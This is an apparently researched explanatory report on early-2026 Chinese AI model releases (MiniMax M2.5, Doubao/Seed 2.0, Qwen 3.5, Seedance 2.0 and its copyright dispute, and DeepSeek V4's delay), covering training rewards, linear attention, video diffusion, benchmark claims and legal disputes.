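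The training program calculates a step's advantage by adding up the rewards from that step onwards and subtracting a baseline. Suppose an agent makes a faulty tool call at step 2, for a reward of -0.1, and completes the task at step 3, for a reward of 1. The total is 0.9 for steps 1 and 2 and 1 for step 3, so the last step isn't penalized for the earlier mistake.

The speed reward encourages the agent to use tools in parallel. If the agent needs five files and each takes ten seconds to arrive, requesting them one by one takes 50 seconds, while requesting them together takes about ten. Moonshot encouraged parallel work in Kimi K2.5 by limiting the number of critical steps. MiniMax measures elapsed time, which is closer to what a user experiences but also depends on how busy the machines are.

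A reward for speed could also teach an agent to skip checks, if the performance reward does not detect the resulting errors. According to mlabonne, early users of the coding platform OpenHands found M2.5 strong but sometimes careless. For example, it pushed code to the wrong branch or ignored formatting instructions. No evidence links these mistakes to the speed reward.

MiniMax reports that M2.5 completed SWE-bench Verified "37% faster" than M2.1. The average time per task fell from 31.3 to 22.8 minutes. The 37% is the increase in tasks completed per hour, from 1.92 to 2.63. A user waiting for a result would save 8.5 minutes per task, or 27%.

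It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the training. The number of tokens per task fell by only 5%, from 3.72 million to 3.52 million. Most of these are earlier text sent to the model again, since a single agent writing at 100 tokens per second, the faster of M2.5's two speeds, could produce at most about 137,000 tokens in 22.8 minutes. MiniMax credits parallel tool calls, among other improvements, for the shorter time. But it also names the speed of its servers as one reason M2.5 is fast, and does not say whether M2.1 ran at the same speed in this comparison.

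### How much of MiniMax's own work M2.5 does

At launch, MiniMax said that M2.5 wrote 80% of the new code committed to the company's projects. It also said the model completed 30% of all tasks in the company on its own, in departments including research, sales and human resources.

The 80% figure is plausible for a company whose engineers use coding agents every day, but MiniMax does not explain how it counted. The figure could be a share of lines of code or of individual changes, and it could include code that engineers rewrote before adding it. MiniMax also does not say what period the figure covers, and it published the figure on the day of the release, when the finished model can't have been in use for long.

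A model can write most of the code while doing much less of the work. Suppose an engineer spends a day designing a system and writes the 100 lines that define it, and the model then produces 400 lines of routine code and tests in ten minutes. The model has written 80% of the code, but the engineer has done most of the work. MiniMax's claims about its next model suggest the same difference. CnTechPost's *MiniMax releases next-gen AI model M2.7 with self-evolution capabilities* (2026) reports that M2.7 took on 30% to 50% of the workload in certain research and development settings. That is well below 80%, even though M2.7 was the better model.

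Other companies should not expect the results MiniMax got from M2.5. Many of the model's training environments came from MiniMax's own work, so it had trained on the kind of task it later did there. A company with different software and habits would give it less familiar tasks.

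## Doubao 2.0 and Qwen 3.5: the models of the large platforms

ByteDance released Doubao 2.0 on 14 February and Alibaba released Qwen 3.5 on 16 February, the last of the main models to come out before the holiday. Unlike Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax, both companies already had huge consumer apps and large cloud businesses to offer new models through. ByteDance kept its models closed and published very little about how they work. Alibaba published the weights of its largest Qwen 3.5 model, with enough detail to calculate how much memory it needs.

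### The four Doubao models

Doubao 2.0 is the product name for a family of four models that ByteDance's research division, Seed, calls Seed 2.0. Three are general-purpose models of different sizes. Pro is for long reasoning and complicated multi-step tasks. Lite trades some quality for speed and is meant for everyday business use. Mini is for customers who send very large numbers of requests at once. The fourth model, Code, is for programming. All three general-purpose models accept images and video, and according to ByteDance Seed's product page, *Seed2.0*, an upgrade in late April added audio to Lite.

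ByteDance made Pro and Code available in the Doubao app and in TRAE, its coding tool. Other companies can pay to use the whole family through Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud service.

ByteDance Seed's *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026) consists mostly of test results and worked examples. Its main text gives no parameter counts, architecture or amount of training data, all of which Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax published for their models. The only training details it gives are that ByteDance added specialised knowledge rare in ordinary text and put extra effort into reasoning and code.

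The card gives more detail on how customers use the models. Its data come from business customers in China who agreed to share them under an incentive programme and may not be typical. Their most common use is analysing unstructured material such as documents and user feedback, followed by education, content creation, and search and recommendation. Coding has a much smaller share. Internet companies account for most of the traffic, while manufacturers and carmakers each account for less than 1%. ByteDance suggests that its earlier models may not have been good enough for those industries.

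ByteDance used this information to decide what to improve. For example, it tested Pro on 912 Chinese instructions of the kind its customers write, such as requests for a sarcastic reply or a title of exactly ten characters. Pro scored 75.3%, up from 72.9% for the previous model, Seed 1.8. It improved most at matching a requested tone (from 61.3% to 76.5%) but got slightly worse at including required content (from 90.5% to 87.8%).

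The models can also use a tool called VideoCut to replay part of a long video at a higher frame rate, so they don't have to process the whole video in detail. On ZeroVideo, a set of hard questions about videos that average 28 minutes, the tool raised Pro's score from 14.5% to 27.9%.

### What ByteDance says the models do badly

ByteDance acknowledges that Seed 2.0 is well behind Claude in coding and behind Gemini in knowledge of obscure facts. On SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual questions, Seed 2.0 Pro scored 36.0%, compared with 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. ByteDance's stated priorities for improvement are building a whole software project from a written description and reasoning from long documents that contain irrelevant material.

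The card is inconsistent about coding. The introduction cites SWE-Evo, a test of upgrading software from one version to the next, as an example of the gap with Claude. The results section reports "distinctive gains" on the same test, although Pro's 8.5% is the lowest score among the five large models in the table and below even Lite's 10.6%.

The models also invent facts. In one example, Pro planned a computer simulation of how cannabidiol, a compound in cannabis, binds to a receptor. The plan was mostly sensible, but Pro made up details of database entries and scientific papers. ByteDance calls this a critical weakness and says researchers would have to check such a plan by hand. On FactScore, which measures the share of correct claims in a model's text, Pro scored 71.2%, Lite 62.4% and Mini 50.4%. ByteDance describes these results as "competitive", which is hard to accept because every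 US model in the comparison scored above 90%.

ByteDance also concedes that the models are weaker at retrieving details from long texts. It says this has little effect on users, but there is reason to doubt that, since its own usage data show that document analysis is the most common business use. On MRCR, a test in which a model must retrieve one of eight similar passages from a long text, Pro scored 54.0%. Lite scored 33.6%, well below the smaller Mini's 51.4%.

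Some of the more specific findings come from language models that ByteDance uses to analyse test results, so they are less certain than the scores. In travel planning, Pro's failures rose sharply when a trip had more than 15 interdependent requirements, such as opening hours and ticket prices. In mathematics, Pro scored 0.87 counting its best attempt at each problem and 0.66 counting its worst, so it solved about a fifth of the problems on some attempts but not others.

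### Qwen 3.5's sizes and training

The main Qwen 3.5 model has 397 billion total parameters, of which 17 billion are active. Each layer has 512 experts. The router sends each token to ten of them, and one more expert processes every token. Willison's *Qwen3.5* (2026) gives the download size as 807 gigabytes. The licence is Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use and, unlike Kimi K2.5's licence, does not require large companies to display the model's name.

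Seven smaller open models followed, ranging from 0.8 billion to 122 billion total parameters. Qwen (2026), the development team's project page, dates three of them to 24 February and the other four to 2 March. NetEase dates the first three to 23 February.

Alibaba also sells access to Qwen3.5-Plus, which Qwen's model card describes as the hosted version of the open model, with built-in tools and a context window of one million tokens, though Willison counts it as a separate, proprietary model. The open model has a window of 262,144 tokens. Users can extend it to about a million, although the usual setting for this may reduce quality on shorter texts. Plus customers therefore pay mainly for the service and for Alibaba's computers.

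Alibaba trained Qwen 3.5 on text, images and video together. Alibaba Cloud's launch announcement, *Qwen3.5*, calls this early fusion but does not say what share of the data was visual or when in training Alibaba introduced it. It is therefore unclear whether Qwen 3.5 was trained on images from the very beginning, the schedule that worked best in Moonshot's experiments. Training on mixed data can be slow because the image network and the language model are best divided among processors in different ways. Alibaba divided each one separately and reports almost the same training speed as with text alone.

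Alibaba also enlarged the model's vocabulary from about 150,000 tokens to 250,000. A larger vocabulary contains more long pieces of text, so the same sentence takes fewer tokens. Alibaba says this makes reading and writing 10% to 60% more efficient in most languages. The company attributes most of the improvement after pre-training to reinforcement learning on a much larger and harder set of tasks. Like Zhipu, it ran generation and training on separate processors.

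### How linear attention works

In full attention, the model stores two lists of numbers for each earlier token: a key, which is used to find the token, and a value, which holds its content. Each new token produces a query. The model compares the query with every stored key and combines the values of the best matches. The stored keys and values are called the KV cache, which grows with every token.

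Linear attention has no such cache, so it needs a constant amount of memory however long the text is, as *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule* (2024) explains. It uses a grid of numbers of fixed size, S, and updates it at each token. Three-quarters of Qwen 3.5's layers use a version called Gated DeltaNet, which Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh introduced in *Gated Delta Networks* (2024). For each token, with key k, value v and query q, the layer does the following:

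1. It fades the memory by multiplying S by α, a number between 0 and 1. An α near 0 clears the memory, which is useful when the text changes subject.
2. It looks up what the faded memory already holds under the new key, which is αSk.
3. It subtracts this from the new value and adds the difference to the memory under the same key. Another number between 0 and 1, β, controls the strength of the correction.
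4. It multiplies the updated memory by the query to get the layer's output.

In symbols, where kᵀ is the key written as a row:

new S = αS + β(v − αSk)kᵀ

output = (new S)q

A small example shows how this can lose information. Suppose each value is a single number, each key is a pair of numbers, and α and β are both 1. The memory is then a pair of numbers that starts at (0, 0). Token A has the key (1, 0) and the value 5. Token B has the key (0, 1) and the value 3. After both tokens, the memory is (5, 3), and a query that matches A's key correctly returns 5.

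Token C has the key (0.6, 0.8) and the value 10. For that key, the memory gives 5 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 = 5.4. The layer multiplies the missing 4.6 by the key and adds the result to the memory, which becomes (7.76, 6.68). A query for C now returns 10, but a query for A returns 7.76 instead of 5. Full attention would have kept all three values.

Yang and colleagues call this a memory collision. When a text has more tokens than each key has numbers, the keys can't all be independent, so collisions are unavoidable. Each key in Qwen 3.5's linear layers has 128 numbers. Each of these layers has 64 separate memories, which helps, but a 200,000-token text still far exceeds what they can store exactly.

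Yang and colleagues measured the loss in models with 1.3 billion parameters by hiding a number in a long text. Gated DeltaNet retrieved it in 99.8% of tests at 2,000 tokens and 92.2% at 4,000, but only 29.6% at 8,000. Both parts of the method helped, since at 4,000 tokens a model that only faded its memory scored 56.2% and one that only corrected it scored 18.6%.

Qwen 3.5 is far larger than these test models, and it also keeps full attention in every fourth layer. Raschka explains that these layers give the model direct access to earlier tokens, which the fixed-size memory can't provide.

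### Memory at 4,000 and 200,000 tokens

Qwen 3.5 has 60 layers, 15 with full attention and 45 with linear attention. A full-attention layer stores two keys and two values per token, each with 256 numbers, for 1,024 in all. At two bytes per number, the 15 full-attention layers need about 31 kilobytes per token. A linear layer stores 64 grids of 128 × 128, or about a million numbers, regardless of the text's length. The 45 linear layers need 0.09 gigabytes.

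The table compares Qwen 3.5 with two imaginary versions that use the same layers in different proportions.

| | 4,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention in all 60 layers | 0.49 GB | 24.6 GB |
| Qwen 3.5 (15 full, 45 linear) | 0.22 GB | 6.2 GB |
| Linear attention in all 60 layers | 0.13 GB | 0.13 GB |

Below 1,024 tokens, a linear layer needs more memory than a full one. At 4,000 tokens, the design saves about a quarter of a gigabyte, which hardly matters next to 807 gigabytes of weights. At 200,000 tokens, it saves about 18 gigabytes for each conversation.

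The saving matters most to a company that serves many users, because all users share one copy of the weights but each conversation needs its own memory. A server with eight Nvidia H200 chips has about 1,128 gigabytes of memory, of which about 321 remain after the model is loaded. If nothing else used that memory, it could hold 51 conversations of 200,000 tokens each, compared with 13 if every layer used full attention.

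Alibaba reports that Qwen 3.5 generates text 8.6 times as fast as Qwen3-Max with a context of 32,000 tokens and 19 times as fast with 256,000. These figures measure a server's total output, so a single user would not necessarily see the same speedup. Qwen3-Max has more than a trillion parameters, so the difference in size probably explains part of the gain. Qwen3-235B-A22B is a fairer comparison because it has 22 billion active parameters, close to Qwen 3.5's 17 billion. Qwen 3.5 is 3.5 times as fast as that model at the shorter length and 7.2 times as fast at the longer one. The gain roughly doubles with length most likely because the models' attention differs.

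It is less clear how much the design lowers quality. MiniMax had abandoned a similar mixture because it weakened reasoning. Alibaba's first model with the new design, Qwen3-Next, was not very competitive. The Kaitchup, a newsletter about running language models cheaply, notes that Qwen3-Next performed worse than a smaller Qwen3 model, though it was trained on less than half as much data. The newsletter concludes from Qwen 3.5 that the design works well at a larger scale.

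Qwen 3.5 shows that a strong model can use linear attention in most of its layers. But Alibaba also changed the data and the reinforcement learning, and did not publish a version with full attention for comparison. On two tests of understanding long documents, Qwen 3.5 matched or slightly beat Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Neither test isolates exact recall, and the announcement includes no results on RULER or MRCR, which test it more directly.

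### A closed app and open weights

ByteDance's closed models give users a reason to come to its own products, and the company can use what it learns there to improve the next model. According to the model card, ByteDance based its priorities on real requests, which supports the second point. ByteDance Seed's *Seed2.0* page on GitHub also reports that daily token use has grown 500-fold.

There is less evidence that keeping the weights private made Doubao popular. The app was already well ahead in December, before Seed 2.0 existed. DeepSeek, whose models are open, had the second most popular chatbot in the QuestMobile data that Baptista cites. Gordon attributes ByteDance's success with users to product design. Keeping the weights private does prevent other cloud companies from selling the same model more cheaply.

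Alibaba's strategy is to let developers start with a free model and then sell them computing power and a managed service. In the model card, it recommends the paid service to users who don't want to maintain their own servers. Gordon reports that the open models have won over developers from Southeast Asia to the Middle East, and that Meta trained its Muse Spark model partly with Qwen. The International Olympic Committee, which was already an Alibaba partner, also built a system on Qwen for the 2026 Winter Olympics.

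But adoption does not necessarily bring in money. A company that runs Qwen on its own servers pays Alibaba nothing, and one that rents servers can choose another cloud provider. Alibaba's net income fell 66% while it spent heavily on infrastructure. By April it had released some newer models without open weights, at least at first, and was raising prices. Gordon suggests that pressure to earn money may be behind this change. If so, Alibaba had concluded that open weights alone did not bring in enough paying customers.

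The two strategies also overlap. ByteDance has released some smaller models openly, including Seed-OSS and Seed-Coder, and sells its closed ones through its own cloud business. Alibaba promotes a consumer app and had closed models before Qwen 3.5.

ByteDance has since released Seed 2.1, and Alibaba's later models include Qwen3.8-Max. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, cites Seed 2.1.

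## Seedance 2.0: video generation and the copyright dispute

Two days before releasing Doubao 2.0, ByteDance launched Seedance 2.0, which generates video and sound together. In blind votes, users preferred its clips to ones from Google's Veo 3.1 and OpenAI's Sora 2. But within eight days of the launch, five Hollywood studios and their trade association had sent ByteDance letters accusing it of copyright infringement.

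### How a model turns noise into video

A 15-second clip at 24 frames per second has 360 frames. At 1280 × 720 pixels and three colour values per pixel, that is about a billion numbers, too many for a model to process directly. Developers therefore first train one network, the encoder, to compress video and another, the decoder, to reverse the compression. In a typical design, each position in the compressed grid covers 8 × 8 pixels across four frames and holds 16 numbers. This reduces the clip to about 21 million numbers, one forty-eighth of the original.

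To generate a clip, the program works on a compressed grid from the start:

1. It fills the grid with random numbers, or noise.
2. The main network estimates how to get from this noise to a video that fits the user's text and reference material.
3. The program changes the grid slightly in that direction and returns to step 2, often dozens of times.
4. The decoder turns the finished grid into frames, and a separate decoder turns compressed sound into audio.

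The network learns step 2 from real videos. In one common method, the training program mixes each compressed video with noise:

mixture = (1 − t) × video + t × noise

Here t is a random number between 0 and 1. The network takes the mixture as input and learns to predict the noise minus the video. Suppose one number in the grid is 2 in the video and −1 in the noise. At t = 0.5 the mixture is 0.5, and the correct prediction is −3. Subtracting half of −3 from 0.5 gives the video's original value of 2. In practice the program takes many small steps, because pure noise is compatible with almost any video, so the first predictions are blurry averages of the possibilities.

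Many models make the result follow the text more closely by predicting twice at each step, once with the text and once without, and exaggerating the difference. If the network predicts 1.0 without the text and 1.2 with it, a guidance strength of 5 gives 1.0 + 5 × 0.2 = 2.0. Reference images and clips usually pass through an encoder too, so the network can take a face or a camera movement from them.

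The main network is usually a diffusion transformer. It uses attention, as language models do, but it processes the whole clip at once instead of adding one token at a time. If it groups the example's grid positions into blocks of four, it has 324,000 blocks and compares about 105 billion pairs of them. As with text, the number of pairs grows quadratically with length, which is one reason video generators make short clips.

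### What ByteDance discloses

*Seedance 1.5 pro* (2025), ByteDance's paper on the previous model, describes a diffusion transformer with two branches and a module that connects picture and sound. This lets the model match lip movements to speech while generating the video and audio together. ByteDance fine-tuned the model on high-quality examples, then used reinforcement learning based on human preferences.

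ByteDance has published little about how Seedance 2.0 works. It calls the architecture "unified" and "sparse", and "sparse" could refer to a mixture of experts or to sparse attention. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the architecture, parameter count, training data and training methods as undisclosed.

*Seedance 2.0* (2026), ByteDance's technical paper on the model, says users can combine text with up to nine images, three video clips and three audio clips. In one of ByteDance's examples, the first image contains a storyboard, and three others show the character, the setting and the props. The model produces clips of 4 to 15 seconds at 480p or 720p, with two-channel sound. A single clip can contain several shots, and the model can plan the cuts and camera movements itself. It can also extend an existing video or change one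 character or action in it.

ByteDance acknowledges that the model has trouble keeping several characters consistent and rendering text accurately. The company also says the sound is occasionally distorted and lip movements can go wrong when several people speak.

### Blind votes and ByteDance's own tests

The best independent evidence of quality comes from Arena, a website created by researchers from the University of California, Berkeley. Users see two clips from unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer, and Arena converts the votes into ratings similar to chess ratings. On 8 April 2026, Seedance 2.0 led the text-to-video ranking with 1450 points, ahead of Veo 3.1 with 1371 and Sora 2 Pro with 1364.

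On the Elo scale used in chess, a 79-point lead means that users would prefer Seedance's clip to Veo's about 61% of the time. In the ranking for videos made from a starting image, Seedance led xAI's Grok Imagine by 29 points, or about 54% to 46%. These leads are clear, but they don't support a US developer's claim, quoted by Asia Society, that Chinese video models were "two full generations ahead" of publicly available US ones.

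Arena marked both of Seedance's ratings as preliminary, and the text ranking included only 2,702 votes on the model. Its lead in that ranking was still well outside the margins of error, which were about 15 points. Arena's "rank spread" is the range of ranks that the margin of error allows, but ByteDance misreads the model's spread of 1 to 1 as evidence that it was best in every respect.

Kling 3.0, developed by Douyin's main short-video rival, Kuaishou, was not among the top five models in the text ranking, so these votes do not give a direct comparison with it. ByteDance included Kling in its own tests, which scored models from 1 to 5. It measured qualities such as motion stability automatically and had experts judge qualities such as aesthetics without knowing which model had made each clip. The table gives the average scores for videos made from text.

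| | Seedance 2.0 | Kling 3.0 | Sora 2 Pro | Veo 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | 3.75 | 3.10 | 2.69 | 2.73 |
| Following instructions for the picture | 3.43 | 2.78 | 2.81 | 2.59 |
| Aesthetics | 3.67 | 3.36 | 2.82 | 2.88 |
| Sound quality | 3.63 | 2.74 | 2.76 | 2.62 |
| Match between picture and sound | 3.75 | 2.78 | 2.65 | 2.54 |
| Following instructions for the sound | 3.56 | 2.54 | 2.92 | 2.24 |

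ByteDance chose the tasks and the scoring rules, which may have favoured its model. For example, four of the 17 sound categories are Chinese dialects, Chinese conversation, variety shows and opera. But Seedance also scored highest for sound quality in English, with 4.17 to Kling's 3.17, so the choice of language doesn't explain its lead.

In the same tests, Sora 2 Pro followed instructions better than Seedance on abstract subjects and on framing, and Veo 3.1 did better on objects and animals that move like people. When given a starting image, Kling preserved it almost as well as Seedance, scoring 3.18 against 3.31. ByteDance left Grok Imagine, the runner-up in Arena's image ranking, out of this comparison.

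Seedance 2.0 was therefore ahead of Veo and Sora in both the votes and ByteDance's tests. Only ByteDance's tests measured its lead over Kling, though ChinaTalk also judged Seedance the better model, particularly at keeping characters consistent between shots. According to ifeng's *中国AI闪电战* (roughly "China's AI blitz", 2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report, OpenAI has since shelved Sora because it cost too much to run.

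### Did Douyin give ByteDance its lead?

ByteDance owns Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, which gives it access to an enormous collection of video. ChinaTalk reports that software engineers credited this collection for the model's cinematic quality. The claim came from a *South China Morning Post* story. A reader commented under ChinaTalk's article that the person quoted in that story does not work for ByteDance, which would make the claim an outsider's inference.

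ChinaTalk finds the training data explanation convincing because the others seem weaker. Video models have similar architectures, and US export controls limit Chinese companies' access to the best chips, so data is the most obvious remaining advantage. ChinaTalk adds that US companies face closer copyright scrutiny and may not be able to train on as much video.

However, access to Douyin's videos alone can't explain Seedance 2.0's score of 3.75 for motion in ByteDance's tests. ByteDance already owned Douyin when it built Seedance 1.5, which scored 2.39, below Kling 2.6, Veo 3.1 and Sora 2 Pro. Google has a comparable collection in YouTube, and Kuaishou has its own video app, but both companies' models scored lower than Seedance 2.0. ByteDance may have used more or better-selected Douyin videos for the new model.

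ByteDance credits the sparse architecture and joint training on several kinds of material. Its experience with human feedback may have helped too, since a model trained on people's preferences should do well when people vote. The company has not published an experiment that separates these causes. Douyin probably helped, but there is no direct evidence of how much.

MediaPost's *ByteDance Must Face Suit Over Scraping* (2026) reports that ByteDance must face a lawsuit over claims that it copied YouTube videos to train models such as MagicVideo, another of its video generators.

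### A voice from a photograph

Soon after the first limited release, the technology blogger Pan Tianhong gave Seedance a photograph of his face but no recording of his voice, and it produced a video with a voice close to his. In another test, it generated what appeared to be parts of his company's office building that he had not shown it. ChinaTalk wrote that this suggested the models might have had access to data they were not supposed to have.

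The model most likely reproduced the voice because its training data included Pan's own videos. A model trained on many clips of one person speaking can learn to connect the face with the voice. Pan's videos are public, so the result would not show that ByteDance used private files, though Pan may never have agreed to this use. The office is weaker evidence that Pan's videos were used, because the model could have been trained on other videos of it or simply generated a plausible office.

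A better test would use photographs of people who have never published a video. If the model also reproduced their voices, it could not have learned them from public videos. If it only produced voices typical of their age and sex, it probably learned Pan's voice from his clips.

ChinaTalk says ByteDance responded by suspending certain voice features, while Asia Society says it suspended the option to upload real faces. Both could be true, since a ban on uploading real faces would also stop people from obtaining a voice that way. By the official launch on 12 February, ByteDance required identity verification or legal authorisation to use a real person's portrait as a reference.

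### The clips and the letters

On 11 February, the Irish director Ruairi Robinson posted a Seedance video of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt. PetaPixel's *ByteDance and Hollywood Reach Agreement Over AI Video IP Rights* (2026) reproduces the post, in which Robinson said the prompt was two lines long. Rhett Reese, who co-wrote the *Deadpool* films, responded that it was "likely over for us", according to WTOP's *Hollywood groups condemn ByteDance's AI video generator, claiming copyright infringement* (2026). Other users made clips with characters from *Star Wars*, Marvel films and *Stranger Things*.

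On 12 February, the Motion Picture Association (2026), which represents the major studios, accused ByteDance of launching the service "without meaningful safeguards". Disney sent a cease-and-desist letter the next day. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the letter listed examples featuring Spider-Man, Darth Vader and Grogu, often called Baby Yoda. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA objected to the use of its members' faces and voices. Paramount Skydance also sent a letter.

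ByteDance told the BBC on Sunday 15 February that it would strengthen its safeguards, according to Shepparton News. This did not satisfy the studios. Warner Bros. Discovery wrote to ByteDance's general counsel, John Rogovin, who had once held the same job at Warner Bros. On 17 February, Netflix threatened "immediate litigation", according to TheWrap's *Netflix Slams ByteDance’s Seedance 2.0 as a ‘High-Speed Piracy Engine’*. Sony Pictures also sent a letter.

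The association sent its own letter on 20 February, its first to a major AI company. Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026) reports that the association demanded a written list of ByteDance's specific measures by 27 February.

### The claims about training and about outputs

The studios made two different accusations, and new safeguards can answer only one of them.

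The first allegation is that ByteDance copied films and series without permission to train the model. In its letter, Disney said ByteDance had used Disney's works for training without paying. *Seedance 2.0 sparks backlash* (2026), from the European Commission's IP Helpdesk, reports that Sony asked ByteDance to remove Sony's material from the training data. A filter that blocks Spider-Man would not meet that demand, because the model's parameters would still reflect what it had learned from the films.

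This claim is hard to prove from outside. A recognisable Grogu suggests that the model was trained on pictures of him, but they could have come from trailers or fans' videos. Users can also upload images, so a clip of Grogu may only show that someone supplied his picture. Clips made from a short text prompt, with no uploaded image, are better evidence of what the model was trained on.

Even if the studios proved the copying, ByteDance could argue that it was fair use, a US exception that depends partly on whether the use harms the market for the original. Disney's licensing agreement with OpenAI for Sora would help the studios because it shows that AI companies were willing to pay for such material. If ByteDance trained the model outside the United States, it could also point out that US copyright law generally doesn't cover copying done entirely abroad.

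The second accusation was that ByteDance's clips reproduced and distributed Disney's characters and were derivative works (new works based on protected ones). A court can judge this by comparing a clip with the original, without examining the training data.

It is harder to decide whether ByteDance is responsible for a clip that a user requested. Warner Bros. Discovery argued that it is, because the model came "pre-loaded" with Warner's characters and users were only building on that, according to its letter quoted in TheWrap's *Warner Bros. Condemns ByteDance AI Videos of DC Superheroes, ‘Game of Thrones’*.

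Disney, Warner Bros. and NBCUniversal are already arguing a similar point in their copyright case against Midjourney, a US company whose software generates images. In March 2026, the US Supreme Court limited the liability of internet providers for their customers' infringement, and Midjourney says that ruling should narrow the case. Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* reports the studios' reply that companies can still be liable for intentionally promoting infringement. If the studios lose that argument, they will have to rely more on claims that Midjourney itself made the copies.

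Copyright does not protect an actor's face or voice, so Cruise or Pitt would have to rely on other laws, such as state laws against the commercial use of a person's likeness. A settlement with the studios would not necessarily resolve such claims.

### The delayed release and the August agreement

ByteDance had planned to release Seedance 2.0 worldwide in mid-March as an app and a service for businesses. The Decoder's *Hollywood copyright complaints force Bytedance to shelve global launch*, citing The Information, reports that ByteDance shelved the plan while its lawyers dealt with the copyright complaints. Caixin's *ByteDance Halts Global Rollout of Seedance 2.0 Amid Copyright Dispute* (2026) confirmed the suspension on 16 March, citing sources close to the company.

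The next day, US senators Marsha Blackburn and Peter Welch called on ByteDance to shut the model down and delete unlicensed works from its data. Their letter, published in *Blackburn, Welch Call on ByteDance to Shut Down 'Seedance 2.0'* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2026), repeats a user's claim that Seedance copied the most expensive shot in the film *F1* for nine cents. That price seems too low, since one reseller later charged 30 cents per second, or $1.20 for the shortest possible clip of four seconds.

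After a short suspension, ByteDance began offering the model on 26 March to some paying users of CapCut, its video editor. The first countries were Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Mexico, the Philippines, Thailand and Vietnam, according to The Next Web (2026). ByteDance then opened the model to businesses in more than 100 countries through its cloud service, but not in the United States, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance rolls out Seedance 2.0 to 100 countries*. The model eventually reached US users through CapCut.

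The international versions had more restrictions. CapCut's *Unlocking New Creative Possibilities with Dreamina Seedance 2.0* says that the company had added technology to block protected characters and that users could not make videos from images or clips containing real faces. Business customers could instead choose from more than 10,000 virtual people. ByteDance also added visible and invisible watermarks, and a digital record in each file that identifies the video as AI-generated.

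On 17 August, ByteDance and the Motion Picture Association signed a memorandum of understanding on safeguards for Seedance and the image generator Seedream. Business Standard's *China's ByteDance signs AI copyright pact with Hollywood trade group* (2026) reports that both sides will continue to work on the safeguards together. TheWrap's *MPA and ByteDance Introduce AI Guardrails to Protect Intellectual Property on TikTok* notes that they did not readily share details. The association says ByteDance acted on its feedback, according to TechNode's *ByteDance adds AI guardrails after MPA copyright dispute* (2026). The association's statement is better evidence than ByteDance's own assurances, but neither side has published figures on how often the filters fail.

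News reports of the agreement mention no payment, licence or removal of training data, so the agreement seems to deal with the outputs and leave the training claim open. No studio appears to have sued ByteDance over Seedance by early December 2026, so no court has ruled on either claim. The YouTube lawsuit may test the training question first, but it concerns other ByteDance models, and the decision to let it proceed does not settle whether the company broke the law.

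The protections are part of Seedance 2.5, released on 31 July. This version doubles the maximum clip length to 30 seconds and accepts up to 30 images, 10 video clips and 10 audio clips.

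## DeepSeek V4: the model that did not come before the holiday

DeepSeek did not set a release date for V4 before the holiday. People expected it in February mainly because of one news report, which other outlets repeated. The company released a preview of the model on 24 April, 66 days after the Lunar New Year, and the official versions in July and August.

### What the press reported before the holiday

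On 9 January, The Information, a US technology news site, reported that DeepSeek planned to release V4 in mid-February. According to Digital Today, the report cited two people with inside knowledge and warned that the date could change. The same people said V4 had beaten Claude and GPT models at coding in tests by DeepSeek's employees. The report also credited V4 with a breakthrough in handling extremely long coding prompts, according to CGTN (2026). Reuters could not verify these claims.

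The warning about the date soon disappeared from the coverage. A short Reuters item by Sharma (2026), *DeepSeek to launch new AI model focused on coding in February*, leaves it out. Five weeks later, The Standard still cited only The Information for its claim that a launch was imminent.

A second leak contradicted the first. The *South China Morning Post*, also citing unnamed sources, reported that DeepSeek would release only a minor update to V3 before the holiday, because its trillion-parameter flagship needed more training. Newsquawk's *DeepSeek is expected to only release a minor upgrade to V3* summarises that report.

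Analysts had no inside information about V4. The Star's *DeepSeek stays mum on next AI model release* (2026) describes them looking for clues in DeepSeek's research papers while the company stayed silent. The investment bank Nomura expected V4 to use two new designs called mHC and Engram, according to iTiger's *DeepSeek's New Model Approaches Release*.

By 14 February, the marketing blog Digital Applied had published what looked like a full specification. *DeepSeek V4* (2026) listed one trillion total parameters, 32 billion of them active, and a price about a fiftieth of OpenAI's. Those parameter counts are almost exactly Kimi K2's, so they may have started as a guess based on an existing model.

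### The million-token test

DeepSeek did change its chatbot that week. Wallstreetcn's *Is the new model from DeepSeek here?* (2026) reports that on 11 February some users who opened the app received a prompt to try an updated version. Chinese companies often test a new model on some of their users before announcing it. The updated version had a longer context window of a million tokens, and TrendForce's *DeepSeek Expands Context Tenfold as Zhipu Rolls Out New Model* (2026) reports that its knowledge cut-off moved from July 2024 to May 2025.

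Many users concluded that they were talking to V4. ChinaTalk thought this was possible and noted that the chatbot mentioned its million-token window when asked who it was. That reply confirms the window but doesn't show that the model was V4.

DeepSeek had done more than change a setting, because a model needs further training or a search tool to learn about another year of events. The minor V3 update in the second leak would also explain the newer knowledge, but the million-token window makes V4 more likely. By DeepSeek's later figures, V3.2 needs ten times as much memory as V4-Pro for a text of that length, so offering it for free would have been expensive. The chatbot was therefore probably running an early version of V4, though DeepSeek has not confirmed this.

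### Why V4 was late

According to Tech Jacks Solutions, the most widely circulated explanation was that DeepSeek had trouble training V4 on Ascend chips, Huawei's alternative to Nvidia's. Tech Jacks Solutions attributes this explanation only to analysis "in the AI community".

The delay may have started with R2, the planned successor to R1. In August 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that DeepSeek had failed to train R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips. Officials had encouraged the company to use them, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025). SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept the Ascend chips for inference.

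Later reports give a similar account. index.vn, relaying the Chinese outlet 36Kr, says the attempt took nearly a year and mentions frequent crashes, slow chip-to-chip communication and Huawei engineers working at DeepSeek's headquarters. IEEE ComSoc's *China's open source AI models to capture a larger share* reported in January that DeepSeek had tried Chinese chips for its next flagship model, found them inadequate and used Nvidia's for at least part of the training. If these reports are right, the chips could have delayed V4 by taking up the year before its training, even if that training went well.

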